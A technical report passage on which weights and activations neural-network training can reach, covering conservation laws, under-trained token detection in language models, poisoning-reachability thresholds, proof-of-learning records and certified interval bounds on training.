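A conserved quantity that is a weighted sum of the weights survives finite steps exactly, because it has no curvature. The softmax classifier in the table is an example. It turns a score for each class into probabilities. The slope for the weight from feature j to class i is

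(predicted probability of i − target probability of i) × (value of feature j)

In a softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy, each example's loss has a slope with respect to each class's weight on a feature. This slope is the feature's value times the difference between the predicted and target probabilities for that class. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so these slopes add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of a feature's weights over the classes, whatever the step size.

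In the first layer, training also exactly preserves the part of each unit's incoming weights that is at right angles to all the training inputs. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by some number, so every update lies in the *span* of the training inputs, the set of all vectors that such sums can produce.

If the training set contains 10,000 pictures of 30,000 numbers each, the updates to each first-layer unit's weights span at most 10,000 dimensions, so the weights keep their starting values in at least 20,000 dimensions. If an input is at right angles to every training picture, training can therefore change the unit's activation on that input only through the bias.

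The constraint is much weaker for a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights to every patch of a picture. Its updates are sums of patches, and even a few pictures usually contain enough different patches to span every direction.

Momentum keeps weight updates in the span of the training inputs, since it only adds past gradients together. Weight decay shrinks the part of the weights outside that span by a known factor. Adam's updates generally leave the span. If the only training input is (1, 2), plain gradient updates are multiples of (1, 2), but the simplified version of Adam changes both weights by the same amount. Even Adam doesn't change the weights on an input coordinate that is always zero, because their gradient is zero.

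Symmetry imposes a constraint that also holds under Adam. Two hidden units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same gradients. If the optimiser also starts with the same running averages for both, they stay identical at any step size. Their activations are then equal on every input, so any activation vector in which they differ is unreachable. The constraint also applies to GELU networks, even though they have no conservation laws. Random initialisation almost surely avoids identical units, and dropout, which switches off units at random during training, can separate them.

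Under gradient flow on a smooth loss, units that start out different cannot become identical in finite time. Identical units stay identical when the flow is run backwards, so any units that became identical would have to have been identical from the start.

### Finding tokens that training never used

The span constraint has a practical consequence for language models. A *tokenizer* splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a list of weights, called an *embedding*, for each token. This lookup is equivalent to a first layer whose input is 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. If a token never appears in training, its input is always 0, so its embedding keeps its initial value, apart from any weight decay.

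Anyone who knows the initial weights and the weight decay schedule can test whether a token appeared in training. If the token's input embedding has changed in any way other than by decay, the token must have appeared. The test requires separate input and output embeddings. Some models use the same weights for both, so training changes every embedding whenever the model predicts a token.

Initial weights are rarely public, so Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, look for indirect signs of "glitch tokens", which can make a model produce garbled text. Such tokens, including the well-known SolidGoldMagikarp, exist because developers often build the tokenizer from different data than they use to train the model.

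For models with separate input embeddings, Land and Bartolo look for unusually short embeddings, because embeddings typically start small and weight decay shrinks unused ones further. For models that share weights between the input and output embeddings, they rely on how training changes the output embeddings. Tokens that are never the right answer all receive similar updates that lower their scores, so their embeddings come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and measure the angle between this average and every other embedding.

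They then test the most suspicious 2 per cent of the vocabulary with prompts that should make the model repeat each token. A token counts as confirmed if the model always gives it a probability below 1 per cent.

OLMo's training data is public, so the method could be checked against it. The indicators of under-training correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in the data. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the most suspicious 2 per cent found 175 of those 191.

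The number of confirmed tokens varied widely between models:

| Model | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 639 |
| GPT-J 6B | 200 | 999 |
| Llama 3 8B | 556 | 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 | 2,966 |

GPT-NeoX probably has so few under-trained tokens because its tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data. SolidGoldMagikarp is a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

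*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, which shares its input and output weights, many of the longest embeddings belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens. Rare tokens therefore do not always have short embeddings. Many of the 141 previously known GPT-2 glitch tokens never appear in OpenWebText, a public imitation of the model's training data.

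Later work has applied the idea to other models. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a LessWrong post, examines the embeddings of an open-weight OpenAI model. About 936 are unusually short, including those of reserved tokens and of bytes that never occur in valid text. The post infers that these tokens were probably absent from training and that weight decay shrank their embeddings. *MUTANT* (2025) adds dummy tokens that never occur in training and looks for other tokens with similar embeddings. It found far fewer of these similar tokens with a tokenizer that included multi-word tokens than with a standard one trained on the same text.

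Other detectors rely less on the size or direction of embeddings. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchHunter, which looks for dense clusters of embeddings, and GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. Fixing a known glitch token may not require retraining. *GlitchPatch* (2026) splits the affected text into different tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

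## Which weights some training data could produce

Conservation laws rule out some weights based on where training started. Another kind of test is whether any training data would make gradient descent stop at a given set of weights. If none would, gradient descent cannot settle there, wherever it starts.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) developed this test in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* to study data poisoning, in which someone adds corrupted examples to a training set to make the model worse. The mathematics applies to any added data.

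### Cancelling the gradient

Lu and colleagues keep the original training data and let the added data vary. Let g₀ be the average gradient of the original examples at the target weights w, and g₁ the average gradient of the added examples there. Let ε be the ratio of added to original examples. The target is *poisoning-reachable* if some permitted added data give

g₀ + εg₁ = 0

The gradient over the combined data is then zero, so gradient descent that starts at w stays there.

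Each possible example has its own gradient at w, and a dataset's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients. The averages that datasets can produce form a *convex* set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Mixing g₀ with each of these averages, in the proportions that ε fixes, gives another convex set. Geometrically, the target is poisoning-reachable exactly when this second set contains zero.

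With no added data, the second set is the single point g₀. The set grows as the ratio rises, so a target reachable at one ratio is also reachable at any larger ratio. If zero lies outside the set even when all the data can be chosen freely, no dataset makes training stop at w. This happens with the loss e^(−w) from the earlier example because its slope is negative at every w.

### Why least squares allows every target

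Suppose a model predicts w·x from an input x, and the loss is ½(w·x − y)². The gradient is

(w·x − y)x

The input can point in any direction, and a suitable y gives the factor multiplying it any value, so the gradient of a single example can be any vector, including −g₀/ε. Every target is therefore poisoning-reachable with any positive ratio, however small.

This requires that inputs and values of y be unlimited. With one added example per hundred original ones, the added gradient has to be a hundred times as long as the original. In a trial with two-dimensional data, Lu and colleagues reached the target at every ratio they tried, but the added points lay further from the original data when the ratio was smaller. If no allowed example has a gradient at w longer than M, the target is unreachable whenever g₀ is longer than εM.

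### A threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression sorts examples into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), where t = y(w·x) is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The gradient is

−yx / (1 + e^t)

and its inner product with w is

−t / (1 + e^t)

This has no upper limit, but it never falls below about −0.278, the value at t ≈ 1.278. An average of such numbers cannot fall below −0.278 either, so w·g₁ ≥ −0.278 for any added data. Taking the inner product of w with the condition g₀ + εg₁ = 0 gives w·g₀ = −ε(w·g₁), and therefore

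ε ≥ w·g₀ / 0.278

For example, if w·g₀ is 0.14, the ratio of added to original data must be at least about 0.5, so the added data must make up at least about a third of the combined set.

The inner product w·g₀ is the rate at which the loss on the original data rises when all the weights grow in proportion. When it is positive, the target's predictions are too confident for the original data, and the added data must support the extra confidence. Examples that the model classifies correctly push the weights to grow, but this effect fades as t increases, which limits how much each example can contribute. When w·g₀ is negative, there is no minimum ratio. Lu and colleagues prove that the threshold is exact if the added inputs can be any vectors.

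They also give a small example with three inputs, where 1 and −1 have positive labels and 0 has a negative label. The model has a slope and an intercept. Training on these examples ends with a slope of 0 and an intercept of ln 2, which means odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a positive label for every input. Suppose the target instead has slope 0 and intercept 2 ln 2, which means odds of 4 to 1. At this target, w·g₀ is about 0.185, so the threshold is about 0.66. Adding one example to the original three gives a ratio of only 0.33, so no single example can produce the target, whatever its input and label. Adding two positive examples at input 0 can produce it, because there are then four positive labels to one negative and the gradient at the target is exactly zero.

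Halving all the weights of a logistic regression leaves its classifications unchanged but lowers its confidence, which lowers the threshold. For one target on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this reduced the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54.

### How well the threshold predicts experiments

A neural network's last layer is a linear classifier applied to the activations of the layer before it. Its part of the gradient must also be zero, so the same argument gives a minimum ratio for networks with any number of layers. A target whose ratio is below this minimum is unreachable, but one above it may still be unreachable because the earlier layers impose further conditions.

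With more than two classes, 0.278 must be replaced by a larger number. For ten classes it is about 1.10, which makes the proven minimum ratio about a quarter as large. Lu and colleagues still used the two-class threshold in their experiments because it predicted the results better.

To test it, they directly altered trained models to lower their accuracy and used the resulting weights as targets. They then searched numerically for added data that would cancel the gradient at each target, and retrained the models from scratch on the original and added data. The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points. TinyImageNet, like CIFAR-10, is a collection of small photographs.

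| Model and data | Two-class threshold | Loss at target | Loss after retraining, ratio 0.1 | Loss after retraining, ratio at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression, MNIST | 1.15 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| three-layer network, MNIST | 2.48 | 20.0 | 9.8 | 19.1 |
| convolutional network, MNIST | 0.98 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 21.7 | 16.4 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 24.8 | 16.1 | 22.8 |

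At the threshold, the retrained model's loss of accuracy was within about two points of the target's in every case, though similar accuracy doesn't show that the weights were the same. The logistic regression lost most of its accuracy at a ratio of 0.1, less than a tenth of the threshold. The threshold limits which exact weights training can reach, but other weights may perform almost as badly.

The size of the remaining gradient is more direct evidence. In the three-example problem, the target had a threshold of 0.67 (the paper's rounding of the figure above), and the search failed at a ratio of 0.52 with every step size it used. After Lu and colleagues divided the target by 1.1, which lowered its threshold to 0.51, the search succeeded at once. On a two-dimensional problem with two classes, the search also began to succeed close to the predicted ratio. In problems with more dimensions,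 it often needed a ratio above the threshold, probably because the optimisation was harder.

On MNIST with a ratio of 1, the gradient stopped shrinking before it reached zero for targets whose two-class threshold was above 1. But the proven minimum ratio for the three-layer network in the table is about 0.63, so a failed search at a ratio of 1 does not prove that the target is unreachable.

### What a vanishing gradient leaves out

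The condition g₀ + εg₁ = 0 does not depend on where training starts or what path it takes. This matters little for least squares and logistic regression, because their losses are convex. If such a loss has a single minimum, gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point.

A network's gradient can also be zero at a saddle point, which training from random initial weights almost surely avoids, or at a minimum that a conserved quantity prevents training from reaching. The weights (1, 2) in the two-weight network are an example of such a minimum.

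Training can also reach weights that don't meet the condition, because a run can pass through weights where the gradient is not zero, or end there when it has used up its permitted steps. In this report's terms, weights can be poisoning-reachable without being weight-reachable from a given start, or the reverse.

### Starts that lead to bad solutions

The initial weights can determine which of many perfect fits to the training data a network reaches. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) showed this for image classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of the data at each step. A *global minimum* is a setting of the weights where the loss is as low as possible. It is bad, in the paper's sense, if the network fits the training images but does poorly on new ones.

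Starting at a bad minimum would not show that training can reach one, so Liu and colleagues built their starting weights without using the correct labels. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorised the labels, then used its weights as the start for ordinary training on the correct labels.

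For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average test accuracy over five runs was:

| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Constructed start |
|---|---|---|
| plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| with weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| with data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| with momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| with all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the images. Training accuracy was at least 99.99 per cent in every row, so the networks being compared fit the training data equally well. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with four kinds of network on four sets of images, and plain SGD lost up to 40 points of test accuracy.

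Plain SGD moved the weights from the constructed start by only 21 per cent of their final length, compared with 95 per cent from a random start. With all three additions, the distance from the constructed start was about 12 times the final length. Part of that increase arises because weight decay shortens the final weights, and the distance is divided by their length.

Whether these bad minima count as weight-reachable from a random start depends on which labels are allowed during training. Training an ordinary randomly initialized network on random labels produced the constructed start. If the labels may change during a run, the two stages together are a permitted run from a random start to a bad minimum. If every label must be correct throughout, the experiment doesn't show that these minima can be reached from a random start.

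### A recorded run as a proof game

A complete record of a training run can show that training reaches some weights, just as a proof game shows that a chess position can be reached. A vanishing gradient shows only that training could stop at those weights. Under the definition in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a model could come from a dataset if and only if a valid record using only that dataset leads to its weights. A record is valid if each recorded set of weights is within a tolerance of what the training step computes from the previous set. With a tolerance of zero, a valid record that begins at permitted starting weights proves that the final weights are reachable.

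In *Proof-of-Learning*, the record of a training run contains the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch, a cryptographic fingerprint of those examples, and settings such as the step size. A verifier using ordinary hardware cannot check the whole run at once, because errors build up. For a small network on CIFAR-10, re-running one step gave an error of about 0.1 per cent of the distance between two independently trained networks. Re-running all 78,000 steps from the same start with the same batches gave an error of about 95 per cent of that distance, or 57 per cent with settings that remove some of the randomness. The verifier therefore restarts each check from recorded weights.

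Unlike a proof game, which begins from a single known position, training may have many permitted starting points, so the verifier has to check that the record begins at one of them. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own record. If it began from random weights, a statistical test compares the weights in each layer with the claimed distribution. The test is sensitive enough that, in experiments, at least one layer failed it after an average of seven updates on CIFAR-10 and after a single update on the harder CIFAR-100. Passing the test shows only that the values have a plausible spread, not that they were drawn at random.

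Someone with only the final weights might try to work backwards, as in retrograde analysis. If the loss is smooth and the steps are small, each possible batch gives exactly one set of preceding weights. But the original batches are unknown, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Jia and colleagues, who devised proof-of-learning, took networks trained for 50 steps and worked backwards through the same number of steps. The weights they reached did not look like random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, the worst-fitting layer had a p-value of around 10⁻²⁸, meaning that random starting weights would almost never fit so badly. Jia and colleagues conjecture that working backwards always takes at least as much computation as training.

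*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows that the tolerance for rounding noise allows false training records, and that it is an open problem whether final weights determine a unique training path. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness against false records as an unsolved problem.

### Different data that give the same weights

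Even an exact record does not prove which data a developer used. Take a model that predicts wx, with the squared loss. One batch contains the examples (1, 1) and (7, 1), where the first number is x and the second is y. Another contains (5, 1) and (5, 0.6). The total gradient of either batch is

50w − 8

The two batches therefore give the same step from every weight. Runs on either batch with the same starting weight and step sizes pass through the same weights and, if they converge, end at w = 0.16. A record that names either batch is valid.

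A counting argument shows that such coincidences are unavoidable for many larger models. Suppose the starting weights, the order of the data and the arithmetic are fixed, so that each dataset leads to one final setting of the weights. A set of 50,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 1.2 billion bits to store, while a network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million. There are therefore far more possible datasets than settings of the weights, so many different datasets must produce exactly the same weights. Nearly all of these datasets are meaningless noise, however, so it does not follow that any two realistic datasets ever produce the same weights.

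For realistic data, Thudi and colleagues prove an approximate result. If a batch contains b examples drawn independently from the same source, the probability that its average gradient is at least ε from the overall average is at most

σ² / (bε²)

where σ² is the total variance of a single example's gradient. With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this is 1 per cent. Two batches with no example in common then have gradients within 0.2 of each other with a probability of at least 98 per cent. For any tolerance above zero, large enough batches make it possible to replace one dataset with another that shares no examples with it.

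*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) appears to support the opposite conclusion. It bounds the volume of the set of examples whose gradients are within ε of a given example's gradient. For linear regression and one-layer networks, this volume is at most proportional to ε, and when ε is small enough, at most proportional to ε^d, where d is the number of values in an example. If d is ten, making such a small ε ten times smaller lowers the bound by a factor of ten billion. For a broad class of smooth losses, the exponent is (d − r)/2, where r is the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on the gradient.

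The two results are compatible because Thudi and colleagues fix the tolerance and let the batches grow, while Dixit and colleagues fix the batch size and tighten the tolerance. Dixit and colleagues conclude that close substitutes would usually be atypical examples, which a statistical check of the data could in principle detect. But a small volume does not rule out substitutes, and the two batches above match exactly.

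Exact substitutes are also hard to find when the examples have to be valid. Suliman and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks, matching a batch's gradient means solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. But pixel values must lie between 0 and 255, and each label must name a single class. They conjecture that finding a different valid batch may be computationally infeasible, even for logistic regression. They also report an earlier proof by Baluta and colleagues that the known substitution methods cannot achieve zero error, though this does not rule out exact substitutes found by other methods.

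Examining the final weights can still rule out some datasets, as the embedding test for unused tokens does. But if two datasets can produce the same weights, the weights alone cannot show which one the developer used.

This matters for *machine unlearning*, which aims to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model, for instance after a person withdraws consent. Some researchers had defined success as reaching weights that training without those examples could have produced. Thudi and colleagues object that the original weights may already meet this definition, so the developer could claim success without changing anything. They argue that an auditor has to check the procedure that produced the weights. Publishing fingerprints of the data before training would stop a developer from substituting other data later, but it would not reveal a run the developer had already completed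 in secret.

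## Enclosing every weight that training can reach

We usually can't prove that certain weights are unreachable by replaying training on every permitted dataset, because there are too many runs to replay. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a region of weight space that is certain to contain the result of every permitted run, so any weights outside it are unreachable.

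The method extends an algorithm from Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. The method fixes the starting weights, the order of the data, the step size and the number of steps, so only the data itself may vary. For example, up to n examples may be changed by a limited amount, removed, or replaced with entirely different ones. The method follows the permitted runs step by step, whereas conservation laws can hold for any data and the gradient condition for target weights ignores the path that training takes.

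### Two steps by hand

Suppose a model predicts wx, and its weight w starts at 0. The only training example has the input x = 1 and a label y that may be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. The loss is ½(w − y)², so the gradient is w − y. The step size is 0.1.

At the start, the gradient is between −1.1 and −0.9, so the first step takes w to somewhere between 0.09 and 0.11. For the second step, interval arithmetic combines the extreme values of w and y:

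smallest gradient = 0.09 − 1.1 = −1.01

largest gradient = 0.11 − 0.9 = −0.79

Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from the weight gives the new bounds:

lower bound = 0.09 + 0.079 = 0.169

upper bound = 0.11 + 0.101 = 0.211

A weight of 0.25 is outside this interval, and w cannot equal it at the start or after one step either. No permitted run of at most two steps comes within 0.038 of it. A third step can reach it, because that step can take w anywhere from about 0.244 to 0.298.

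The exact range after two steps is slightly narrower than the interval. Each step turns w into 0.9w + 0.1y, so after two steps w ranges from 0.171 to 0.209. The interval test is sound, but it is incomplete because it fails to detect that a weight of 0.210 is unreachable.

The extra width arises because w appears twice in the calculation. The upper bound uses 0.11 for the old weight but 0.09 for the same weight inside the gradient.

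This error compounds because each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.1 but the exact range's width by 0.9, then adds 0.02 to both. After 50 steps, the interval is about 23 wide and the exact range only 0.2. Smaller steps don't help if training has to cover the same distance. After 500 steps of size 0.01, the interval is about 29 wide.

In this example, writing the step as 0.9w + 0.1y before applying interval arithmetic removes the error, because w then appears only once. A network generally has no such simple formula, because its gradient depends on products of many weights and on which units are active.

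### One iteration on a network

The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound for every weight in the network. In each iteration, it does the usual training calculation for each example in the batch, using intervals instead of single numbers.

The calculation starts with the forward pass, which computes an interval for each activation, layer by layer. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints, and ReLU applies to each endpoint separately. The output is an interval for the prediction. With a squared loss, subtracting the label's interval from it gives bounds on the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction.

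The backward pass then carries these bounds back through the layers. If a unit's input could be positive or negative, the slope of its ReLU is bounded between 0 and 1. This gives an interval for every entry of the example's gradient. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues note that finding the exact range of these entries is NP-hard in general.

The algorithm next bounds the average gradient over the batch. Suppose four examples have gradients of −2, −1, 0 and 3 for one weight, and one example may be removed. Removing −2 gives the largest average, about 0.67, and removing 3 gives the smallest, −1. If examples may change only by a limited amount, the algorithm instead finds how far each one could raise the gradient and adds the n largest increases to the upper bound. It finds the lower bound in the same way.

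Replacing a training example with an arbitrary one could change the gradient without limit, so the training procedure must clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. With κ = 3 and one replacement, the average in the case above can range from −1.5 to 1.25. The resulting bounds apply only to runs that use the same clipping.

Finally, the algorithm updates the bounds for each weight:

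new lower bound = old lower bound − step size × largest average gradient

new upper bound = old upper bound − step size × smallest average gradient

If the bounds before a training step contain every weight that a permitted run can have then, the bounds after the step do too. The bounds are exact at the start, so they remain valid after any number of steps. Together, the regions from all the steps therefore contain every weight-reachable point.

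Combining the gradients adds excess width in two more ways. The algorithm chooses the worst n examples separately for each weight, although a real change to the data would affect the same examples for all weights. It also allows n changes in every batch, even if the rules allow only n in the whole dataset.

Gradient clipping alone limits how far training can move a network's weights. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses regions that contain all the weights that training on any dataset of a given size could reach. One of its experiments takes 200 steps with step size 0.05 and clips gradients at 0.1, so no data can move any weight by more than 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. The same calculation works for a network of any size, but the limit is too loose to be useful when there are many steps.

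### Intervals, polytopes and mixed-integer programs

Separate bounds for each weight form a box, which cannot represent relationships between weights. If two weights always stay equal, the box still contains points where they differ. A *polytope* is a region with flat faces, defined by linear inequalities, so it can include a condition such as w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0.1. Computing a polytope requires solving an optimisation problem for each face.

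*Mixed-integer programs* can represent training exactly for some losses, including the squared loss. They describe the whole run as a list of equations and inequalities, and a solver searches for the largest or smallest value that a weight can have. Some of the variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU unit with input u between L and U and output z, the conditions are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ Ua, z ≤ u − L(1 − a)

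where a is 0 or 1. If a = 1, they force z to equal u, and if a = 0, they force z to be 0. The values of a therefore record the on/off pattern.

The number of these variables grows quickly, because each unit needs one for every example in every batch. A network with 100 hidden units, trained for 100 steps on batches of 1,000, needs ten million variables. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem easier, and so does replacing products of variables with linear limits. With both changes, the problem becomes a *linear program*, whose permitted solutions form a polytope. The bounds remain sound but become wider.

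Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues compared these approaches on a classifier with ten weights. They trained it for 14 steps on 128 points that form two interlocking crescents, and allowed one label to change. The table gives the sum of the widths of the ten final intervals.

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| linear program | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
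| exact products, a between 0 and 1 | 201.9 | 9.2 hours |
| linear limits on products, a equal to 0 or 1 | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
| exact mixed-integer program | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

All the methods except interval arithmetic treated the 14 steps as one problem. Solving the exact program one step at a time, passing only the intervals from each step to the next, took about five minutes but gave a total width of 198.5. Much of the improvement therefore comes from tracking how the steps depend on one another.

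The exact program gave the tightest possible interval for each weight, because some label change took the weight to each end. But the box made from these intervals contains many unreachable points. With 128 labels and at most one change, there are only 129 possible datasets, so training can end at no more than 129 settings of the weights.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the box by including the final test in the same program as the training run. The experiments used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On 100 points in two crescents, the solver found the provably worst case within an hour only when at most five labels could change. Allowing up to five changes gives about 79 million possible datasets, and allowing a sixth gives about 1.3 billion. When the solver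 ran out of time, it still gave a sound bound. In all of these experiments, the faster incomplete methods could not guarantee a single correct prediction.

The same program could probably test whether particular weights are reachable, although neither paper uses it this way. The solver would minimize the distance between the final weights and the target. If it reached zero, it would also have found a dataset that leads to the target, which would show that the target is reachable, as a proof game does for a chess position. If it proved that the minimum is above ε, then no permitted run ends within ε of the target.

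### From weights to activations

Once the weights have bounds, another forward pass gives bounds on the activations for any chosen input. In the two-step example, suppose the model's output wx is passed to a ReLU unit after training. For x = 2, weights between 0.169 and 0.211 give activations between 0.338 and 0.422. The exact range is 0.342 to 0.418.

The input can be an interval too. If x may be anywhere from 0 to 2, the activation after two steps is between 0 and 0.422. The upper bounds after zero and one step are smaller, so an activation of 0.5 is not training-reachable under these rules.

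Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker describe how this calculation bounds every intermediate activation. The papers use the bounds to compute gradients and to certify predictions or losses, but do not test whether a given hidden activation is reachable. Such a test can be inferred from their method. If a unit's value in the activation lies outside its bounds at every training step, no permitted run and input can produce that activation. Similarly, if the upper bound on the input to a ReLU unit is always negative, no on/off pattern with that unit on is reachable.

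This is the closest known approach to a legality test for activations under training, but it can miss unreachable activations even when the bounds for each unit are exact. Suppose two units can each have any value from 1 to 2. Their box contains the activation (1, 2), but if the units started out identical, training keeps them identical and cannot reach it. A bound on the difference between the two units would exclude it.

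A mixed-integer program could in principle include the hidden activation and search for the smallest distance between it and a target. The answer would be exact for a chosen input if the solver finished, but the published exact experiments used linear models, which have no hidden layers.

### Larger experiments

For larger networks, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues used interval arithmetic. They usually trained only part of the network, for a few steps on large batches.

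| Task | Part trained | Training | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| household electricity use | network with one hidden layer of 50 units | one pass, usually in batches of 10,000 | inputs or labels, by limited amounts |
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | linear classifier on 32 features | 3 steps on all 60,000 images | labels |
| eye scans | last dense layer | two passes in batches of 6,000 | pixels or labels, in up to 10% of each batch |
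| steering a car | dense layers of an image network | two passes in batches of 10,000 | labels, by limited amounts |
| film reviews | network with one hidden layer of 100 units | 3 steps on all 40,000 reviews | replacement of whole examples |

The electricity dataset has about two million readings, so one pass takes roughly 200 steps. The researchers tracked bounds on the model's average squared error throughout training, and in one setting these remained informative even when every example could change slightly. The bounds loosened faster in wider or deeper networks and with larger step sizes, and more slowly with larger batches.

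The two-step example shows why batch size matters. If only one example in a batch of 1,000 can vary, and the examples are otherwise identical, the interval after 50 steps is about 0.023 wide instead of 23.

For the eye scans, the researchers first trained a network without one type of abnormality, then added examples of it while training only the last dense layer. The guaranteed accuracy fell below the original network's when the pixels of about 500 scans per batch could change by more than 0.02. When only labels could change, the same drop required about 600 scans. For the steering task, the researchers certified a limit on the squared error, and this limit rose quickly as the permitted change to each label grew.

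On MNIST, the method took a few seconds to find a guaranteed accuracy for each number of changed labels. Another method, which trains 3,000 models and combines their votes, gave better guarantees in every case but took about 20 hours. The voting method limits how many votes a changed example can affect, so it gives little information about which weights an ordinary training run can reach.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, measured how the bounds depend on batch size in a network with 64 hidden units, trained for 330 steps on house prices. They bounded how much a prediction could change if the training data changed, giving less weight to larger changes in the data. The upper bound peaked at about 6 for batches of 250 and 0.4 for batches of 4,000, and stayed close to zero when each batch contained all 16,512 training examples. For a linear model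 trained for 16 steps, replacing interval arithmetic with a mixed-integer program over the whole run reduced the bound from about 0.25 to 0.015.

### Why the method does not yet reach language models

The main obstacle for interval arithmetic is that the bounds widen with every layer and every training step. A language model has dozens of layers and trains for many thousands of steps, so its bounds would probably become too wide to exclude anything of interest. Computing time is a smaller problem. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues estimate that interval arithmetic takes about four times as many operations as ordinary training, and in practice it usually less than doubled the running time.

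Interval bounds are also loose for cross-entropy loss with many classes, and a language model has a class for every token in its vocabulary, which means tens of thousands or more. Exact mixed-integer programs cannot represent cross-entropy, and they are too large to be practical even for modest networks.

Work in 2026 has combined the method with language models but bounded only the weights of small classifiers trained on the models' outputs. Ghitu and Wicker used a fixed text encoder to turn film reviews into lists of 768 numbers, reduced each list to eight numbers and trained a linear classifier on them, so their method had to bound fewer than twenty weights. In another experiment they fine-tuned the encoder, but they used a different training method for it and still bounded only the classifier's weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trained small classifiers on the outputs of Gemma, Qwen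 and Llama models with roughly one to two billion parameters. They obtained useful limits on the gap between training and test performance, but their bounds loosened as they added layers to the classifiers.

When the language model's weights are fixed, training the classifier cannot change the model's activations on a given text. Which activations are reachable then depends only on which inputs the model can receive.

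## Which activations an input can produce after training

After training, with the weights fixed, an activation is reachable only if some permitted input produces it. How much this rules out depends on the inputs, which may vary continuously, like measurements, or come from a finite list, like the prompts of a language model. On/off patterns are the simplest case because there are finitely many of them.

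### On/off patterns in one layer

In a layer of ten ReLU units with two input numbers, each input is a point in a plane. Each unit is on for inputs on one side of a straight line and off for inputs on the other. The ten lines cut the plane into regions, and all inputs inside one region give the same on/off pattern.

Each new line crosses every earlier line at most once. The first line therefore adds at most one region, the second at most two, and so on, which gives at most

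1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1 + 10 + 45 = 56

regions. At least 968 of the 1,024 patterns are unreachable at these weights. For m units and n input numbers, the limit is the number of ways to choose at most n of the m units, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, explain. If the input has at least as many numbers as the layer has units, the limit is 2ᵐ and excludes nothing. A layer of ten units that reads a picture of 784 pixels can therefore show all 1,024 patterns, provided that the pixels can take any value.

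Some patterns have very short proofs that they are unreachable. Suppose three units compute x, y and −x − y − 1 before ReLU. These add up to −1 for every input, so they are never all positive, and the units are never all on. Each pattern in a single layer amounts to a list of linear inequalities. If no input satisfies them all, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction of this kind, and a computer can find that sum quickly.

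Different weights could produce any one of the missing patterns. Reversing the signs of a unit's weights and bias swaps the inputs that turn it on with those that turn it off, so reversing every unit that differs between a reachable pattern and a missing one makes the missing one reachable. The layer could still produce at most 56 patterns with any one setting of the weights. The sign reversal also does not show whether training can reach the new weights.

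The activations are more restricted than the patterns. Within a region, all ten outputs depend linearly on the two inputs, so the reachable activations form at most 56 flat pieces in a ten-dimensional space, each with at most two dimensions. These pieces have no volume in that space, so almost surely no input produces a random list of ten numbers.

### Why deep networks show few patterns

Depth can multiply the number of patterns. Two ReLU units can compute

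t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

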